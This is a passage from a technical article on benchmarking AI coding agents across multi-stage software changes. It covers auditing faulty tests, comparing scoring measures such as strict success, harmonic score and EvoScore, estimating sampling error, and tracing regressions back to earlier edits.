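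*MemTrace* (2026) left out two of SWE-EVO's 48 tasks, one from pydantic and one from scikit-learn, because they failed the benchmark's own validation. Counting them as ordinary failures would have capped scores at 95.8%. Evaluators should rerun the reference solution in their own environment before they test any agent. *Auditing DeepSWE* also argues for running every reference solution against its own tests. When one fails, the maintainers still have to find out whether the fault lies in the solution, the tests or the environment.

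### Faulty patches and valid alternatives

A suite that accepts the reference solution may also accept many wrong ones. To check for this, the evaluator can write faulty patches and confirm that the tests reject them. Fix A from the calendar example, which treats only 2024 as a leap year, would be a good choice.

In SpecPath, Wu and colleagues made each faulty patch by removing or reversing one requirement in the reference solution while keeping the others. The test for that requirement had to fail on the faulty patch. This check is more informative than running the suite on the starting code, where everything new is missing and many tests may fail for the same reason.

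The exercise exposed several mistakes in the evaluation. One supposedly faulty patch was empty. In another task, some test names were incomplete, so Wu and colleagues corrected them and made the test runner report a failure whenever it found no tests. In the Tracecat task, a second copy of the package hid the patched one, so the tests could load the wrong code. Just reading the tests might not have revealed any of these problems.

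Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, applied similar checks to existing benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, they ran the official tests on the reference solution, an empty patch, and the reference solution with one added line removed. They checked by hand any verdict that differed from the intended one, since a patch may still be correct without the removed line. On some benchmarks, they also deleted part of the grader and looked for a submission whose verdict changed. If no verdict changes, either that part adds nothing or the evaluator needs more varied faulty submissions.

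The tests must also accept correct solutions that differ from the reference. Feng and colleagues wrote such solutions for selected FeatureLoop tasks. They also had four models attempt all 123 candidate tasks and checked the results for signs that the tests or instructions were flawed. They kept 61 tasks after this review and the other selection steps.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) suggests another sign that a test may be wrong. If several separately generated programs agree on an answer that differs from the expected one, the evaluator should examine the expected answer. Such agreement helps the evaluator decide which failures to read first, but it doesn't prove the test wrong, because models can share a mistake.

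The same paper describes 28 defects in its own grading. Of these, 24 caused correct work to fail and two let incorrect work pass. The researchers at first blamed the model in all but one of the 28 cases. In one case where the grading was too lenient, after the researchers renamed one output field, a program that should have failed passed every check, including three meant to require exact results.

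The ratio of 24 to two probably understates how often tests accept bad work. Researchers tend to investigate surprising failures and have less reason to examine passes. Faulty patches are useful partly because the evaluator has to examine passes too.

### Audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Even expensive human review leaves many faulty tests in place. According to Zhang and colleagues, 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks in 2024 and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from those that passed the screening.

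OpenAI returned to these 500 tasks in February 2026. It selected the 138 that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. When an engineer reported a fault, another team checked it. They found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 problems:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | They require one particular implementation |
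| Tests too wide | 18.8% | They check behaviour that the description doesn't request |
| Other | 5.1% | Various |

One SWE-bench task with narrow tests comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. To resolve the issue, an agent must make one of pylint's tools include type hints when it draws diagrams of a program's classes. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the developers created as part of their solution but that isn't mentioned in the issue. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error. SWE-bench has a filter meant to exclude tasks like this, but it evidently missed this one.

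The example of wide tests comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The original pull request fixed three problems with the function `nthroot_mod`, and its tests cover all three. The task description mentions only one, a missing root when a number is divisible by the modulus. Models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

Two of the precautions above would probably have prevented these faults. Someone writing tests from the pylint issue alone would have had no reason to import `get_annotation`. A reviewer who traced each SymPy assertion to a sentence in the description would have found no matching sentence for two of the three problems.

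The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a model often failed. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, and the true share could be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362. Choosing tasks this way helps find overly strict tests but not overly lenient ones, since models pass those. Zhang and colleagues cite separate work that found 26 of the 500 tasks had tests that accepted wrong patches.

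This audit also found that models had memorised some solutions, and OpenAI afterwards recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that advice in July 2026, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported. SWE-bench Pro, from Scale AI, has 731 public tasks, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of them are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then reviewed these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. In a separate review with five engineers per task, the engineers judged 249 broken.

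The faults include tests that are too strict, descriptions that leave out tested requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests that are too lenient and accept incomplete work. The engineers identified lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in 4.1%. An evaluator who relies on agents to check tests may therefore miss some that are too lenient.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 66% to 73%. At least 7 percentage points of the top score must therefore have come from broken tasks, through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memorised details.

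Datacurve also audited SWE-bench Pro's grading and reports 8% false positives, where the tests accepted wrong work, and 25% false negatives, where they rejected correct work. Both percentages are probably shares of all the attempts reviewed, because VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports wrong verdicts on about a third of them. Datacurve had an interest in finding faults because it used the result to promote DeepSWE, a competing benchmark.

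OpenAI's audit supports the general conclusion, although its figures aren't directly comparable with Datacurve's. OpenAI counted faulty tasks, while Datacurve counted wrong verdicts, and a submission to a faulty task can still get the right verdict if it is wrong for other reasons. In another audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, the auditor checked the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The auditor reported the problem in the benchmark's repository but received no reply.

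### Migrations that leave behaviour unchanged

A migration replaces the technology underneath a program, such as its language or build system, without changing what the program does. The existing tests pass before the agent starts, so an agent that returns the repository untouched gets full marks. Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because the original program passes those too. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem *Blindness*.

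Their benchmark has 20 migrations of real projects, including one that rewrites cmark, a C library for processing formatted text, in Rust. They grade each submission in three stages:

1. **Migration Audit.** A model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compares the old and new code and answers specific questions about whether the new technology has really replaced the old. It judges each question three times and the majority decides. A single failed criterion rejects the submission.
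2. **Behavioural Tests.** The submission must pass thousands of fixed checks whose expected answers come from running the original program. The 20 tasks have 130,118 checks in total.
3. **Agentic Verification.** Six coding agents each get an hour to find a difference between the two programs. Each must produce a test that passes on the original and fails on the submission, with the same result three times.

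In August 2026, Hong and colleagues tested eight models at various levels of reasoning effort, making 520 runs:

| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Failed the Migration Audit and some fixed checks | 150 |
| Failed the Migration Audit but passed every fixed check | 30 |
| Passed the Migration Audit but failed some fixed checks | 252 |
| Passed both, but a coding agent found a difference | 60 |
| Passed all three stages | 28 |

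Claude Opus 5 did best, with 5 of 20 submissions accepted at its second-highest effort setting. If Hong and colleagues had used only the fixed checks, 118 submissions would have received full marks, including the 30 that failed the Migration Audit.

Five of those 30 submissions, all from the cmark task, were not untouched or copied programs but new Rust code that followed the original C statement by statement. They met seven of the eight criteria, but the judge ruled that the agents hadn't redesigned the program to gain Rust's memory safety. That ruling is partly a judgement about quality, so the evaluator needs to state the requirement in the agent's instructions as well as in the grading.

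To check the model's judgements, two researchers outside the project reviewed 156 runs using the same criteria, without seeing the model's verdicts. They agreed with the model on 140 runs, and the model was stricter in 14 of the 16 disagreements. On cmark they disagreed with the model about one of 26 runs, so they also rejected at least four of the five close translations.

The coding agents found differences that the people who wrote the fixed checks hadn't anticipated. The original go-yaml, which reads a common format for settings files, accepts a comma as the decimal mark in a time, but a version rewritten in Zig treated the same value as ordinary text. A hidden test for such an obscure detail is fair here because the agent's task was to reproduce the original program's behaviour exactly, and it had that program to compare against. The same test would be too wide for a feature request.

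The number of accepted submissions depends heavily on which agents do the checking. The two that used Claude Opus 5 found a difference in 55.7% and 53.4% of the submissions they examined, compared with 21.6% to 26.1% for the other four. Without those two, 46 submissions would have passed instead of 28. An evaluator who later adopts better checking agents should also run them on the earlier submissions, or newer models will face a harder test than older ones did.

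## Scoring a sequence of changes

After a run, the evaluator knows which tests passed at every stage and can combine these results into a score in several ways. Suppose a repository starts with 100 passing tests. Each of three stages adds 10 more, and an agent works through the stages on its own code:

| After stage | New tests passed | Earlier tests failing | Tests passing in total |
|---|---|---|---|
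| 1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 100 | 110 |
| 2 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 110 | 116 |
| 3 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 120 | 118 |

The 10 earlier tests failing at the end include the 4 that the agent broke at stage 2 and never repaired. The final code passes 118 of 130 tests, or 91%, but this pass rate says little about the agent, because the untouched starting code would have scored 77%. Benchmarks therefore use other measures, which give very different results for this one run:

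| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Strict success on the whole sequence | 0 |
| Share of stages with strict success | 1/3 |
| Share of stages whose new tests all pass | 2/3 |
| SWE-Milestone's harmonic score | 0.81 |
| SWE-CI's EvoScore, weight 1 | 0.49 |
| SWE-CI's EvoScore, weight 2 | 0.54 |
| SWE-CI's zero-regression rate | 0 |
| FeatureLoop's discounted score | 0 |

### Strict success and success on one stage

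A stage is a *strict success* if all current and earlier requirements pass together. In the example, only stage 1 qualifies. Stage 2 fails because of the 4 broken tests, even though the agent met every new requirement.

SlopCodeBench and FeatureLoop extend this standard to a whole sequence in different ways. SlopCodeBench counts a problem as fully solved only if every stage was a strict success when the agent submitted it. FeatureLoop's measure, *StrictPass*, depends only on the final code. An agent that broke 4 tests at stage 2 and repaired them at stage 3 could succeed in FeatureLoop but not in SlopCodeBench. StrictPass suits a user who needs a working program only at the end, while SlopCodeBench's rule suits one who releases the program after every stage.

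Whole-sequence success is easy to understand, but it can't rank agents if they all score zero. None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues evaluated in 2026 fully solved any of the 36 problems. The researchers therefore ranked models by their results on individual stages. These scores vary more, but they depend on when a mistake happens. An agent that breaks one test in a ten-stage sequence, never repairs it and does everything else correctly gets 1/10 if the mistake happens at stage 2 and 8/10 if it happens at stage 9.

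To separate new work from inherited failures, SlopCodeBench also reports success *in isolation*, which leaves out the tests from earlier stages. In the example, stages 1 and 2 succeed in isolation, but stage 3 doesn't because two of its own tests fail. A third measure, *core* success, requires passing only the tests for behaviour that the specification states or shows in an example.

GPT-5.5 had strict success on 29 of SlopCodeBench's 196 stages (14.8%), success in isolation on 55 (28.1%), and core success on 131 (66.8%). In 26 of the 55 stages where the new work was correct, or nearly half, an older requirement was failing. Earlier mistakes can still affect success in isolation, because the agent has to build on its own code and an old fault can make a new test fail.

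The choice between these measures can decide which model leads. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* lists newer results, including some for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026:

| Model | Strict | In isolation | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.29% | 32.14% | 70.92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.33% | 31.63% | 69.39% |

Snorkel AI ranks GPT-5.6 Sol first because it leads by one stage when each stage is scored in isolation. GPT-6 Astra leads by four stages on strict success, which is the better measure for someone who wants the whole program to keep working.

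All these percentages are out of the full 196 stages, and stages that an agent didn't reach count as failures. Without this rule, an agent that crashed after an easy first stage could outscore one that continued into harder work.

### Recall, precision and their harmonic mean

Strict success gives no credit for partial work. If a stage has 17 new tests and more than 6,000 old ones, as the average SWE-Milestone stage does, a single failure makes the whole stage a failure. Deng and colleagues therefore use two measures that allow partial credit. *Recall* is the share of the requested work that the agent completed. *Precision* compares the tests the agent fixed with those it broke:

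```
recall    = new tests passed / all new tests

precision =            new tests passed + 1
            ----------------------------------------------
            new tests passed + earlier tests failing + 1

score     = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

The added 1 prevents a division by zero when the agent changes nothing. The last line is the *harmonic mean*, an average that stays close to the lower of its two inputs. In the example:

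| Stage | Recall | Precision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10/10 = 1.00 | 11/11 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10/10 = 1.00 | 11/15 = 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 9/19 = 0.47 | 0.60 |

The average is 0.81, the highest score in the comparison, because the agent gets substantial credit for two stages that weren't strict successes.

This calculation counts the 4 inherited failures again at stage 3. If it counted only the 6 tests newly broken there, the average would rise to 0.84. Counting inherited failures makes sense if the score is meant to describe the state of the program, but it makes precision a poor measure of how careful the agent was at each stage. Suppose that in a fourth stage the agent passed all 10 new tests and broke nothing, but left the 10 old failures unfixed. Its precision for that stage would be only 11/21, or 0.52.

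The same issue affects one of the paper's main findings. Deng and colleagues added up recall and precision over each run. Total recall grew almost linearly, while total precision levelled off. They conclude that agents can still implement new features late in a sequence but can't stop regressions from accumulating. The results support this, but the levelling off doesn't show that agents break more tests at later stages, because a few early failures left unrepaired would have a similar effect.

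Precision also depends on how many new tests a stage has. SWE-Milestone's stages average 1.1 fail-to-pass tests in Apache Dubbo, a Java framework, and 97.2 in scikit-learn. If an agent breaks 10 old tests while passing one new test in Dubbo, its precision is 2/12, or 0.17. If it breaks 10 old tests while passing 97 new ones in scikit-learn, its precision is 98/108, or 0.91. The agent breaks the same number of tests in both cases, so differences in precision between projects may partly reflect how their developers divide up tests.

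The combined score doesn't distinguish an agent that does nothing from one that implements nothing and breaks 500 tests. Both score 0 because they have zero recall, even though the first has perfect precision. Evaluators should therefore publish recall and precision alongside the combined score.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenHands harness had the highest harmonic score, 38.03%, but it fully completed only 8.46% of stages. Gemini 3 Pro in Gemini CLI fully completed 13.37%, the highest share of any configuration, but it made less partial progress than Claude Opus 4.6 and scored 24.25%.

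Both percentages are averaged first within each project and then across the seven projects. This stops projects with many stages from dominating, but it gives the stages unequal weight. A stage in Navidrome, a music server with 9 stages, counts about two and a half times as much as a stage in go-zero, a web services framework with 23.

### Normalised change and EvoScore

SWE-CI measures how far the agent has moved from the starting code `c₀` towards the target `c*`. If `n(c)` is the number of relevant tests that code `c` passes, its *normalised change* is:

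```
a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / (n(c*) − n(c₀))    if n(c) ≥ n(c₀)
a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / n(c₀)              if n(c) < n(c₀)
```

A value of 1 means that the agent has reached the target, 0 means no net progress, and −1 means that every test that used to pass now fails. Gains and losses use different scales. In the example, a net gain of 10 tests from the starting point gives a score of 10/30, or 0.33, while a net loss of 10 gives −10/100, or −0.10.

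*EvoScore* averages the normalised change over all rounds, with a weight `γ` that can make later rounds count more:

```
EvoScore = Σ γⁱ a(cᵢ) / Σ γⁱ
```

With a weight of 1, all rounds count equally. With a weight of 2, each round counts twice as much as the one before. Treating the three stages of the example as rounds gives:

```
a(c₁) = 10/30 = 0.33
a(c₂) = 16/30 = 0.53
a(c₃) = 18/30 = 0.60

γ = 1:  (0.33 + 0.53 + 0.60) / 3              = 0.49
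γ = 2:  (2 × 0.33 + 4 × 0.53 + 8 × 0.60) / 14 = 0.54
```

Because progress is cumulative, the score rises with the heavier weight even though the agent's work got worse. A perfect agent would have values of 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and score 0.67 with weight 1 and 0.81 with weight 2. The example run gets 73% of the perfect score with weight 1 but 67% with weight 2.

An evaluator with fixed stages can correct for this by comparing the agent's result at each stage with the reference solution for that stage. The values are then 10/10, 16/20 and 18/30, and the weighted average falls from 0.80 to 0.71 when the weight rises from 1 to 2. SWE-CI needs this correction less because its agents can work towards the whole target from the first round.

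Normalised change also hides regressions that new work offsets. Between stages 2 and 3, the example agent passed 8 new tests and broke 6 old ones, a net gain of 2. An agent that passed 2 new tests and broke none would have the same normalised change. SWE-CI therefore also reports a *zero-regression rate*, the share of tasks in which no test goes from passing to failing at any point. The example run wouldn't count towards this rate even if the agent had fixed every regression by the end. An agent that never edits the code would have a perfect rate, so this measure is useful only alongside one that rewards progress.

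### SWE-CI's protocol and results

SWE-CI's architect and programmer work under stricter rules than most coding agents. After each round, an external program runs the tests and gives the architect details of any that should pass but don't. When choosing requirements, the architect is instructed to prioritise import errors over ordinary failures, shared code over special cases, and prerequisites over the features that depend on them. For each requirement, it describes the location, the current problem, the expected behaviour and how to check the result, but it doesn't write the code.

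The programmer can read the tests but can't change them. Neither agent may run tests, so the programmer has no direct way to find out before the round ends whether an edit broke something.

Chen and colleagues evaluated 20 models from eight providers in 2026. Most had zero-regression rates below 0.25, and only two, both Claude Opus models, exceeded 0.5. Most models also reached the full target in fewer than half of the tasks.

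An agent can have a zero-regression rate of 0.25 and still avoid regressions in most rounds, because a task can last for 20 rounds and one regression in any of them is enough to fail. If the rounds were independent, an agent that avoided regressions in 93% of them would get through all 20 without one about a quarter of the time. Stronger models also tended to finish in fewer rounds, which gave them fewer chances to break something. The ban on running tests probably lowers the rate further, so the reported figure may not apply to agents that run a test suite before they submit.

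The ranking by EvoScore changed with the weight. Two invented agents show how this can happen:

| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | EvoScore, weight 1 | EvoScore, weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Agent A leads when all rounds count equally, and agent B leads when later rounds count more. Neither weighting is correct in general. Someone who needs a partly working program soon may prefer A, while someone who only needs the final version would prefer B. If each round counts twice as much as the one before, the last four of 20 rounds get about 94% of the total weight, so the early rounds hardly matter. Evaluators should choose the weighting before they see the results, or publish scores for several weightings.

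Evaluators also need a rule for agents that finish early. Suppose an agent reaches 0.5 in the first round and 1 in the second, then stops. With weight 1, its average is 0.75 over the two rounds it used. If the evaluator carries the final value forward to round 20, the average is 0.975.

As the weight becomes very large, EvoScore approaches the normalised change in the last round. Chen and colleagues describe this limit as the share of fully solved tasks, which isn't quite right because the normalised change still gives partial credit. For the example run, the limit would be 0.60, although the agent didn't reach the target.

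### Whether EvoScore measures maintainability

Chen and colleagues designed SWE-CI to expose code that is hard to change. Such code should slow an agent's progress in later rounds, but progress can also slow because the architect chose the wrong requirements, the later tests need harder changes, or the programmer left an old fault in place.

An agent can also get a high score for code that is never changed again. If it passes every target test in the first round, its EvoScore is 1, however tangled the program is. Models in SWE-CI made most of their progress in the first four rounds, so when all rounds have equal weight, an agent's score depends heavily on how much it can implement quickly. The programmer is also instructed to make only necessary changes and not to expand the scope, which may discourage it from restructuring the code for later work.

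In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly tested how an agent's earlier code affects its later work. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 three-stage sequences of changes from 50 Python repositories. The agent attempted each later stage twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own. The comparison resembles SWE-Shift's paired continuations, except that the two copies of the repository differ in who wrote the earlier code.

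In October 2026, they reported 1,996 such pairs from five coding systems, each with two models, one of them DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Agents succeeded 5.6 percentage points less often on their own code when only the tests for the new task counted, and 14.0 points less often when all earlier tests also had to pass.

Most of this gap came from failures already present in the starting code. Two-thirds of the agents' own starting versions failed at least one earlier test, and only 1.9% of the stages built on those versions ended with every accumulated test passing. Agents also completed the new task 7.6 points less often when they started from such code.

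When the agent's code passed all earlier tests and didn't already solve the next task, however, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers' (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1). Pan and colleagues conclude that later work suffers mainly because the agent's earlier code fails tests, not because it is harder to maintain.

This is good evidence against reading a low EvoScore as a sign of badly structured code. However, SWE-Maintain's changes are small, with a median of 17 lines in the reference solution, and its sequences have only three stages. Poor structure may matter more over 20 rounds or with larger changes.

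EvoScore is therefore better described as a measure of progress towards a target over time. Maintainability can affect that progress, but an evaluator can't tell how much from the score alone. They could find out by restarting some of SWE-CI's later rounds from a reference version that passes the same tests as the agent's code. If the agent then made faster progress, the structure of its own code would be a likely reason it had been slower before.

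### Discounting late corrections

When an agent receives failure reports, two runs can end with equally good programs after very different amounts of help from the user. For FeatureLoop, Feng and colleagues defined *Feedback-Discounted Agent Completion* to take this into account. Each stage gets a weight according to when all the requirements introduced so far first pass:

| When the stage passes | Weight |
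|---|---|
| First stage: on the agent's first response | 1 |
| Later stage: before the user asks for it | 1 |
| Later stage: on the first response to the request | 0.5 |
| After one failure report | 0.2 |
| After two failure reports | 0.08 |
| Not within the allowed attempts | 0 |

The score for a task is the geometric mean of these weights, which for three stages is the cube root of their product. If the final code isn't a strict success, the score is 0.

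The example run scores 0 for that reason. An agent that passed all three stages on its first response would have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and a score of 0.63, the cube root of their product. If it needed one report at stage 2, that stage's weight would fall to 0.2 and the score to 0.46. If it also needed two reports at stage 3, that stage's weight would fall to 0.08 and the score to 0.25.

The discount gives different scores to models that completed the same number of tasks. Four models completed 43 of FeatureLoop's 61 tasks, but their discounted scores ranged from 40.8% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 45.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers chose the weights based on how serious they considered each delay. Other weights could also be reasonable, and might reverse small differences between models.

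One of those choices is hard to justify for some tasks. An agent gets half credit for a later stage unless it implements the behaviour before the user asks for it. But 85 of the 147 later groups of requirements depend on information that the agent couldn't have had earlier, so it loses credit because the user revealed something late. The practical maximum score is also lower for longer tasks. An agent that always succeeds on its first response but never anticipates a request scores 0.71 on a two-stage task and 0.55 on an eight-stage one.

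The zero weight is also severe. If an agent uses up its attempts at stage 2 but repairs the fault at stage 3, the final program can be correct and still score 0.

### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only a small sample of possible tasks. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra completed 44 of FeatureLoop's 61 tasks, or 72.1%. If the tasks are independent, the margin of error is:

```
standard error = √(0.721 × 0.279 / 61) ≈ 0.057
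95% margin     = 1.96 × 0.057          ≈ 0.11
```

The success rate is uncertain by about 11 percentage points in either direction. Feng and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples and here runs from 59.8% to 81.8%. To reduce the margin to 5 points, they would need about 310 independent tasks.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded on only one more task than the four models with 43 successes each, which is far too small a difference to establish that it is better. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of those four, met 86.5% of the final requirements, compared with 82.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

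All the models attempted the same tasks, so the evaluator can compare two of them more precisely by looking only at the tasks where one succeeded and the other failed. Any two of the four tied models had different results on between 6 and 14 tasks. If two models have different results on ten tasks, one must succeed on at least nine of them for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

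Stages from the same sequence are not independent observations. In the example, the 4 tests broken at stage 2 guarantee a strict failure at stage 3 unless the agent repairs them, so the two failures partly record the same mistake. Stages also share a codebase, a test suite and often the same difficult component. A common approximation for the number of independent observations is:

```
effective number = stages / (1 + (stages per project − 1) × correlation)
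```

SWE-Milestone has 98 stages, an average of 14 per project. If the results of any two stages from the same project had a correlation of 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, the 98 stages would provide about as much information as 20 independent ones.

GPT-6 Astra's lead of four stages on SlopCodeBench is uncertain for the same reason. Each problem has three to eight stages, so an early mistake in one problem could account for the whole difference.

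FeatureLoop's 732 runs come from 61 tasks in 34 repositories, so many of them succeed or fail for related reasons. Evaluators can account for this by resampling whole repositories. For the average over all 12 models, Feng and colleagues repeatedly drew repositories at random, allowing repeats, and kept every task and result from each one. They did this 10,000 times and recorded how much the average varied. The success rate with failure reports was 64.1%, with an interval from 53.8% to 72.8%. Treating the runs as independent would have given a much narrower interval, from about 60.6% to 67.5%.

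Repeating runs helps measure how much results vary by chance, but the evaluator has to repeat the whole sequence, because rerunning only stage 3 from the same saved code leaves out the variation in what the agent did at stages 1 and 2. Repeating runs also can't make up for a small number of projects, since a hundred runs on seven repositories still measure performance only on those seven.

With so few projects, even resampling gives only a rough interval, so evaluators should publish the score for each project. In SWE-Milestone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 29.58% overall in Claude Code. On scikit-learn, it scored 93.2% when working from the developers' code but 21.1% when working from its own, the largest drop on any of the seven projects.

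## Tracing a failure to the change that caused it

An agent that fails at stage 6 may have made its mistake at stage 2. An evaluator can trace the failure in three increasingly specific ways. Tracking each test's results across the stages shows when it first failed. Running the same stage from two versions of the code shows whether the agent's earlier work contributed. Reverting edits one at a time can identify the lines responsible.

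### Following each test from stage to stage

For SWE-Milestone, Deng and colleagues recorded the result of every test after every stage. When a test went from passing to failing, they followed it until it passed again or the run ended. They call this record an *error chain* and label the events in it:

| Event | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Root cause | The failure that starts the chain |
| Inherited | The failure carries over to a stage that depends on the faulty one |
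| Induced | Unrelated changes cause the failure |
| Missing | The test does not run |
| Healed | The test passes again |

An invented chain for one test might look like this:

```
after stage 1   pass
after stage 2   fail      root cause
after stage 3   fail      inherited   (stage 3 builds on stage 2)
after stage 4   not run   missing     (the code no longer compiles)
after stage 5   pass      healed
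```

The label for missing tests matters because an evaluator who counted only failing tests would see an improvement at stage 4, even though the program had got worse.

Deng and colleagues analysed the chains of one configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. Inherited failures and missing tests made up a larger share of the events at later stages. This fits their finding that agents kept adding requested features while regressions accumulated.

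To find out why each chain began, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the agent's changes with the reference solution, the written requirements and the test results. The model classified each cause as a *logic error* (the right thing is implemented incorrectly), an *omission* (a required part is missing) or an *extraneous change* (an unnecessary edit breaks something). Chains that began with a logic error accounted for about 57% of all events.

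The 57% is a share of events, not of the agent's mistakes. A mistake that breaks 20 tests for ten stages produces about 200 events, while one that breaks a single test and is gone by the next stage produces two. Inherited failures and missing tests in the logic-error chains made up 12% and 17% of all events, so about half of the 57% consists of after-effects. The percentage also depends on labels from a model in the same family as the agent. Having people label a sample of the chains without seeing the model's answers would show how reliable those labels are.

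The original fault can be very small. In one SWE-Milestone task, the agent had to stop a component of Apache Dubbo from decoding data streams. The reference solution adds a check that makes the component skip the decoding but still accept the stream. The agent wrote the same check but put it in the function that controls whether the component accepts the stream. The component was last in line, so when it rejected the stream, nothing handled it, and three existing tests failed.

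Error chains leave out features that never worked, because the tests for those features never go from passing to failing. An evaluator should track those tests too, starting from the stage when the feature was requested.

### Running one stage from two starting points

A test's history can't show whether the agent would have failed a later stage anyway. Pan and colleagues' paired runs for SWE-Maintain help to answer this, with one run starting from the developers' code and the other from the agent's own.

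One sequence comes from unidiff, a library that reads *patches*, which are text files listing changes to code. At stage 1, the agent had to add a function that builds a patch object from a string. Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote, in simplified form:

```python
# Stage 1
def from_string(cls, diff):
    return cls(diff.splitlines())
```

`splitlines()` splits text into lines and discards the line-ending characters. The developers instead wrapped the string so the library could read it like a file, which keeps those characters. The agent's function failed the hidden tests, but the agent never received that result.

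At stage 2, the agent had to make the class itself accept strings. It read its earlier function and used the same method again:

```python
# Stage 2
def __init__(self, f):
    if isinstance(f, str):
        f = f.splitlines()
```

The new tests failed for the same reason. When the same agent started stage 2 from the developers' code, it wrapped the string the way the developers had and passed.

| Tests | Agent's code after stage 1 | Agent's code after stage 2 | Stage 2 built on the developers' code |
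|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: `from_string` | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Stage 2: strings in the class | Not yet requested | Fail | Pass |

Without the last column, the failure at stage 2 would look like a separate mistake. The comparison and the repeated line of code together make stage 1 a likely cause, although a single pair of runs can differ by chance.

To estimate the effect of chance, Pan and colleagues compared the two sets of runs at stage 1, where both start from identical code. The runs that later continued on the agent's own code had a success rate 1.8 percentage points higher. The average loss of 5.6 points on new tasks at later stages is well above this difference, and it grew from 4.0 points at stage 2 to 7.2 at stage 3. When all earlier tests also had to pass, success fell from 33.6% to 19.6%.

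Two-thirds of the starting versions already failed an earlier test. These versions account for about nine-tenths of the loss on new tasks, because agents lost only 1.4 points when they started from the other third.

Some of these failures may come from narrow tests rather than faulty code. In 26% of the failing versions, names were missing or functions took different inputs than the tests used, which can happen when tests are written for the developers' own interface. In another 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results. Agents that started from versions in this second group still lost 4.4 points on the new task, so mismatched names or inputs don't explain the whole loss.

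A second case shows that the comparison can also mislead. The library parse_crontab used `xrange`, which Python 3 removed. At stage 1, the developers defined `xrange` once for the whole file, while the agent replaced it only where the task needed it. Both versions passed the tests for the first two stages. By stage 3, the file contained newer code from the project's history that also used `xrange`. On the agent's version, 8 of 10 tests failed because the name was undefined.

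Pan and colleagues conclude that the agent had fixed only the symptoms. That conclusion is partly fair, but the developers wrote the newer code knowing that `xrange` was defined. Anyone adding that code to the agent's version would have seen the error the first time they ran it. The failure comes from combining two histories as much as from the agent's edit. The failure also seems inconsistent with the benchmark's stated procedure, which leaves out the commits between the chosen stages.

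Deng and colleagues made a similar comparison over much longer sequences, and scores fell from above 80% to at most 38.03%. Most of the stages that agents fully completed came early and had few prerequisites. On element-web, a chat program, Gemini 3 Flash scored higher when it started from the developers' code than any model, including the more expensive Claude Opus 4.5, did when working through the stages in sequence.

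Part of the gap comes from how Deng and colleagues prepared the tasks. They revised the instructions until leading models typically scored 80% to 90% when starting from the developers' code, but they did not do the same for agents working through the tasks in sequence.

### Reverting one edit at a time

Once an evaluator knows which stage to examine, removing parts of the code can narrow the search. *WEAVE* (2026) describes a method that starts from code including all the pull requests, removes one, and reruns the tests. Any test that now fails depends on the missing pull request. When the remaining code won't compile, an agent reads the tests and the descriptions of the changes to decide which belong together.

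Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, apply the same idea to individual edits. Their method, *Delta Residue Attribution*, has five steps:

1. Replay the agent's edits in order and record which step last changed each line.
2. Divide the final patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines.
3. Revert one block and leave the others in place.
4. Rerun the task's tests. If any fail, the agent's solution needed that block.
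5. Restore the block and repeat with the next one.

If `pass` is 1 when all the tests pass and 0 otherwise, the rule for a block `u` is:

```
needed(u) = 1 − pass(final code without u)
```

In November 2026, they reported results for 7,660 successful runs by 18 models. Because they excluded failed runs, the results show which edits a solution needed and not which edits caused a failure. For a regression, an evaluator could reverse the rule. Suppose test `t` used to pass and now fails:

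```
implicated(u) = pass(t, final code without u)
```

If `t` passes after block `u` is removed, `u` is at least part of the cause. In the Dubbo example, reverting the misplaced check should make the three old tests pass again.

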